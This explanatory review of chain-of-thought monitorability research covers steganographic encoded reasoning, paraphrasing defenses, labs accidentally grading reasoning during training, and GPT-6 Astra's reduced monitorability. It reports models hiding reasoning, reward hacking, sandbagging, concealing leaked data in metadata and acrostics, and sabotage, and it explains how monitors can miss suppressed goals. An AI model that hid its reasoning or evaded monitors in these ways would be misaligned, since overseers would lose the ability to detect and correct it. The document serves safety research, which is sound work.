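Researchers first studied paraphrasing as a defense against steganography in the chain of thought, also called encoded reasoning. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that a model can learn to encode its reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to agree with a user's politics, which it had to infer from the user's birth year and opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age. The model learned to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for an election year. It then agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Opening with one of the same sentences chosen at random didn't help.

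To test paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt built stronger encoding schemes than they expected models to learn, then had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the encoded text. After rewording, almost every scheme carried less than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Even that little can still matter, since one bit is enough to encode whether a user is liberal or conservative. Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of mathematics answers but lowered scores on general instructions by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt argue that paraphrasing at several points in a long chain of thought would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, but they only paraphrased finished text and did not train on it.

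Models at the time didn't seem to rely on such encoding. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that a model mostly reached the same answer when researchers paraphrased the start of its chain of thought and let it continue.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* applies the idea to training. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fine-tuned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the paraphrases. If the original traces depended on hidden information, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

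| Reasoning used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Original traces | Baseline |
| Whole traces paraphrased | Very close to the baseline |
| Traces paraphrased in separate chunks | Slightly lower |
| 5% of words dropped at random | Slightly lower |
| 20% of words dropped at random | Much lower |
| No reasoning, or counting to 3,000 | Poor |

The author tested dropping words only on a weaker base model, where losses were similar for original and paraphrased traces. The counting result suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, not just the extra computation that more tokens allow.

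Commenters pointed out that a paraphraser could preserve a code in a new form, for example by turning every numbered list into a bulleted one. The author replied with a rough estimate that if paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of the link between wording and answers, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole adds more than 50 points. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the result covers only mathematics, where nothing penalized the model for reasoning openly.

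Paraphrasing left accuracy nearly unchanged, but the published examples also show that it made the reasoning a worse account of what the model had found. Where the original model wrote that it would double-check a computation, the paraphrase was sometimes "This is wrong", even though the computation was right. The model trained on the paraphrases picked up the phrase. In one trace, it found the correct sine and cosine of 330 degrees and immediately wrote that they were wrong.

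*Shape of Thought* reports that human-written traces became better training data after a language model paraphrased them, and attributes the improvement to the text being closer to what the model being trained would write itself.

Paraphrasing might not have prevented the hacking in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, because a faithful paraphrase of "I need to pass the tests" still states an intention to pass the tests. Paraphrasing could remove a signal carried only by GPT-4o-mini's wording, so comparing original and paraphrased traces would help show how much of the effect was subliminal. The choice of paraphraser would matter, because a model with the same tendency might reintroduce the signal. Askin and colleagues cite two reports of subliminal learning from paraphrased data.

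### Should developers train reasoning to look tidy?

*How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?*, a LessWrong post about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), argues that developers would lose a useful tool if models switched to reasoning humans can't read, because they could no longer write good reasoning and train on it. The post led to a debate about whether developers should shape reasoning at all. A commenter replied that most people already consider training on human-written reasoning a bad idea. According to the post, even Deliberative Alignment, a method that trains models to reason about a written specification of their behavior, mostly uses text the model generated itself, and some people still worry about it.

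In a related discussion, one participant defended selecting readable traces in which the model appears to reason about the specification. They preferred fine-tuning to reinforcement learning for this, and agreed that simply training a model not to mention hacking would fail. Another participant saw a stronger reason to train on reasoning. Developers usually reward outputs without knowing what produced them, but if the chain of thought partly determines the answer, changing it might change why a model acts as it does. This participant still considered the practice very risky and would use it only for important goals such as instilling good values. They would keep the training brief, limit it to a few domains, and do it early, before the model knows much about its situation. They would also select reasoning the model already produces rather than rewrite it.

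Selecting reasoning has an advantage over rewriting it, because the model actually wrote its answer after the selected text. The perfect-labels experiment also supports the claim that training on reasoning can change behavior. Azarbal and colleagues generated text with an instruction in the prompt, then trained the model on that text without the instruction. Developers also use this procedure, called context distillation, to instill good behavior. If hack-related thoughts can persist after the instruction that caused them is removed, thoughts about a specification might too, though the experiment didn't test this.

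Selecting traces by their appearance raises the same worry. In the earlier leaked-file example, half of the traces mention the file. A developer who selects the traces that look most like sound arithmetic will keep the half that don't, and training on those traces teaches the model to hide the file even though nobody has rewritten or penalized anything.

A small amount of data may be enough to change how a model's reasoning looks. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions about its form. The models became noticeably better at following such instructions on two sets of tests. A model that can control the form of its reasoning has one less obstacle to hiding something, though this result doesn't show that the models would do so.

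Selecting for agreement between reasoning and answer may be safer than selecting for style. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that training on one model's reasoning followed by another model's answers lowered performance on olympiad problems. The loss disappeared when the researchers removed examples in which the reasoning and answer disagreed. This filter would also have caught the trace in which the model planned to return a wrong maximum and then returned the right one. It would not catch the leaked file example, because the tidy arithmetic there agrees with the answer of 30.

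## Records from the training of deployed models

Companies train their commercial models at a far larger scale than the experiments above, but they publish less and rarely repeat a run to test a single change. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek gives three reasons for leaving process reward models out of training. First, developers struggle to define a step in general reasoning. Second, they struggle to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, using a model to score steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining that model takes more compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

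Later methods address some of these objections. PRIME needs no step labels and keeps updating its scorer, while VPPO needs only the location of the first mistake. But researchers tested them on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion, so the results don't show that DeepSeek made the wrong choice.

An earlier version of R1 mixed languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 according to the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly lowered performance. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks before fine-tuning. The language reward is probably orthogonal in Google DeepMind's terms, since a model can describe the same calculation as truthfully in one language as in two. DeepSeek reports the effects on performance and readability, but not on monitorability.

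### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI has a standard way to measure monitorability, which it applies to its own models. A model performs a task, and a monitor, usually another language model, answers a question about what the first model did. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three types of test:

- An intervention test changes the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and asks whether the change influenced the answer.
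- A process test uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a problem that only certain theorems can solve, and asks which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test asks whether the result has a property that researchers can check separately, such as a reward hack.

The score, g-mean², rewards catching real cases and clearing innocent ones in the same way as Xiong and colleagues' score.

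OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to reduce average monitorability meaningfully. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, such as questions with the answer hinted at in the prompt, the reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

The score can also change when the reasoning is no less revealing. In one large training run, OpenAI's score for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to fall at the later steps. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to noise. They had sampled 30 answers to each problem with the intervention and 30 without it, and kept the problem if the target behavior was more common with it. Late in the run, the model mostly wasn't sandbagging. When an intervention has no effect,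 about half of the problems still pass this filter by chance, and the monitor loses points for missing an influence that wasn't there.

The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600 of that run, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualified, so they no longer report a score for those steps. Under this stricter rule, when a behavior occurs about half the time overall, 18 samples per condition can establish an effect only if the intervention seems to raise its rate by about 30 percentage points. Intervention scores therefore mostly measure whether a monitor can detect strong influences.

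### OpenAI's accidental grading

According to Guan and colleagues' April 2026 post, OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought. But that year, the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded some reasoning. Its graders are language models that score rollouts, and the scores feed into the reward. Some graders had received the reasoning as well as the result. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which those graders scored 1.5% of rollouts, and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found the error after it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past training.

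OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses four pieces of evidence that the grading did little harm:

| Test | Result | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't | They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly | An effect smaller than the effect of rewording a prompt |
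| Track the monitorability score through the affected training | Fairly constant | Changes in statements the tests don't cover |
| Train GPT-5.4 Instant again | Score unaffected | Effects specific to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI didn't retrain |
| Run added experiments with pressure on the reasoning | Various amounts of training failed to change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded | Properties that change more easily |

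All but one of the added experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident affected in any released model, so the fourth test is more persuasive than a small demonstration, at least for the properties it covered.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood's author estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused about deploying the affected models. This estimate is one expert's judgment and depends partly on trusting OpenAI. The author found the evidence reasonable assuming the missing details would support OpenAI's case, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected selective reporting. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but left out the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive and which the author considered the most important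 missing fact.

### How a rare suppression could escape the tests

Redwood mainly worries that the grading changed something important but rare. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. During training, the model could learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning. Nothing else about the reasoning would change, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

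Comparing graders would probably not reveal this either. Redwood suggests that two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3% of rollouts because their prompts differ. If access to the reasoning changed the grades on another 0.1%, a comparison based on 10,000 rollouts per pair of graders would have a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, more than twice the effect. The researchers would need over 200,000 rollouts per pair for the effect to reach two standard errors. As a more direct measure, Redwood proposes dividing the average difference in reward between graders with and without access by the standard deviation of rewards in training.

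In this scenario, about 15 rollouts in a million would have received the penalty, since 0.1% of 1.5% is 0.0015%. (Redwood gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, those rollouts would still contain about 150 million tokens, which is a lot of text compared with many academic experiments.

However, the probability of a rare statement also changes slowly. In the earlier calculation, the push was a quarter of the difference in credit because each of the two wordings appeared half the time. More generally, the factor is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one option. For the same penalty, a statement that appears once in a thousand rollouts receives about 250 times less push than one that appears in half of them. This favors OpenAI's conclusion, although a real model could also learn to suppress the statement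 from penalties on related text.

Redwood thinks it is plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the grading taught these models to hide such goals or other concerning thoughts. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they also thought this unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough rollouts to know that the models never mentioned such goals, but outsiders can't check this.

Redwood expects that even if the scenario happened, monitors would probably still detect harmful actions, because the model would likely reason about them when trying to carry them out. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The omission could also spread to new models, because OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes them on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood thinks either this inheritance or feedback spillover from rewards on outputs could easily matter more than the accidental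 grading. It therefore warns companies and activists against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic had already reported similar errors with its Claude models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases, drawing on Anthropic's own risk reports and system card:

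| Models | Reasoning exposed to the reward | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes | A technical error that went unnoticed for a long time |
| Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | A separate, earlier technical error |
| Opus 4 | Share not given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposure |

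"Exposed" is more accurate than the post's "trained against", because a reward function can receive the reasoning without using it, for example if it only runs a test on the final code. It can also reward reasoning that looks careful or penalize reasoning that looks suspicious. The 8% figure therefore measures how often the reasoning could have affected the reward, not how often it did or in which direction. Anthropic's figure is more than five times OpenAI's 1.5%, but its error didn't necessarily do more than five times as much damage.

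A commenter on the post quoted a statement that the error was limited to using graphical computer interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The commenter wondered whether the model might have less control over its reasoning in software engineering, which the error didn't affect. Comparing its control in affected and unaffected tasks would be useful because the same model performs both. But people also write code and office documents differently, so researchers would need to compare any difference in control with the same difference in a model whose reasoning no grader had seen.

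Redwood's strongest criticism is of Anthropic's processes. Anthropic had already found one technical error in Opus 4.6, yet a second one affected three models. Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning, a sample of 100 would include at least one such input more than 99.9% of the time. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

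An automatic test could examine far more training data by changing the reasoning in a sampled rollout, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to catch most faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks. These estimates are rough, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculative.

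Redwood also acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on the reasoning being monitorable, so protecting monitorability was not one of the company's top priorities. The post praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake, but OpenAI's own disclosure later undermined that judgment. Both companies made this error despite knowing the risk, which suggests that a policy needs automated checks to back it up.

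Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes Anthropic's models write out less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and that training pressure is largely responsible. But he doubts the accidents were the main cause. He suggests that Claude models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers and sometimes think in the answer itself, so rewards on answers could also shape reasoning. This would be a form of spillover through shared parameters. He expects such pressure mainly to change how readily a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to, not its ability to do hard reasoning without writing. His post includes no experiment testing this explanation.

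### GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a clear decline in monitorability for the model it released that September. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors with access to different parts of a rollout:

| What the monitor could see besides the inputs | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Less monitorable at most reasoning lengths |
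| Actions and outputs only | More monitorable |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Less monitorable at most output lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, including more traces that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared in several environments once the traces were long enough. It remained in two environments, a test of destructive actions and a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the information missing from the reasoning appeared in the answer.

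Higher monitorability scores for actions didn't always mean that a model was more open. In one test, both models had to leak confidential figures while doing other work. Sol hid them in places such as image metadata and acrostics, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored as more monitorable because it was worse at hiding the leak, not because it tried less hard.

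Like METR, OpenAI measured how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, which OpenAI calls controllability. For traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question, which was about history, correctly.

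That example also shows that some answers depend little on the written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning. But it found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so monitoring may still work for tasks that require written reasoning. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor with access to the full rollout caught almost every attempt, but OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to assign its highest priority to a successful sabotage.

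The decline makes some of Astra's good safety results harder to interpret. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI identified misaligned behavior by judging the chain of thought, so less revealing reasoning could have lowered Astra's count even if its behavior had not improved. Other results suggest the improvement was at least partly real. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data, and the rate fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra.

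### Why these records can't isolate the effect of reward

Astra's reasoning became easier to control during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in this way with earlier models, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the increase. It found that the increase correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning.

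Even if the reasoning was never graded directly, reward could have affected it in several ways. OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, and in Drori and colleagues' experiments, penalties on outputs changed the reasoning models wrote before them. Astra may also have needed less reasoning for many tasks, which would have left more of its reasoning text free to change under weak pressure. OpenAI changed its pretraining data and grading as well, as part of its alignment work on Astra, so a comparison between Astra and Sol combines the effects of all these changes.

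Separating them would require training runs that differ in only one respect:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Graders see the reasoning | Repeat the run with the reasoning hidden from the graders |
| Penalties on outputs spill over | Repeat it with reward targeting, separate models or both |
| The model inherits habits from earlier models | Start from different fine-tuning data |
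| The model needs less written reasoning | Compare models that perform equally well without reasoning |

The second training run of GPT-5.4 Instant is the closest of these records to such an experiment. It showed no effect on the monitorability score, but one rerun of one model isn't enough to determine how large an effect ordinary variation between runs might hide. The results also don't apply directly to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI trained separately.

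The accidental exposures were not random. They occurred in particular environments with particular graders, so any difference between exposed and unexposed rollouts might come from the tasks themselves. In the small experiments on penalized reasoning, by contrast, researchers knew exactly what they had penalized and could repeat the run without the penalty. The companies' records show that reasoning in widely used models can reach a grader and that monitorability can fall from one model to the next, but they don't show that the two are connected.

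### Current policies and outside checks

OpenAI says it aims to avoid "strong" pressure on the reasoning, which is a weaker commitment than banning all pressure. It has also promised to report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. In the Astra system card, it added that it will not accept further decline in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It is also studying alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activations and training that encourages monitorability without teaching the model to hide things.

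Later in September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company was evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Testing during training is an improvement because a developer who finds a decline early can still change the run. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

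Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of these claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Two of the claims it will assess bear directly on reward design: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

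Apollo will have access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training, which Redwood's reviewers lacked. It plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi thinks the assessors are a good choice, but points out that they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.
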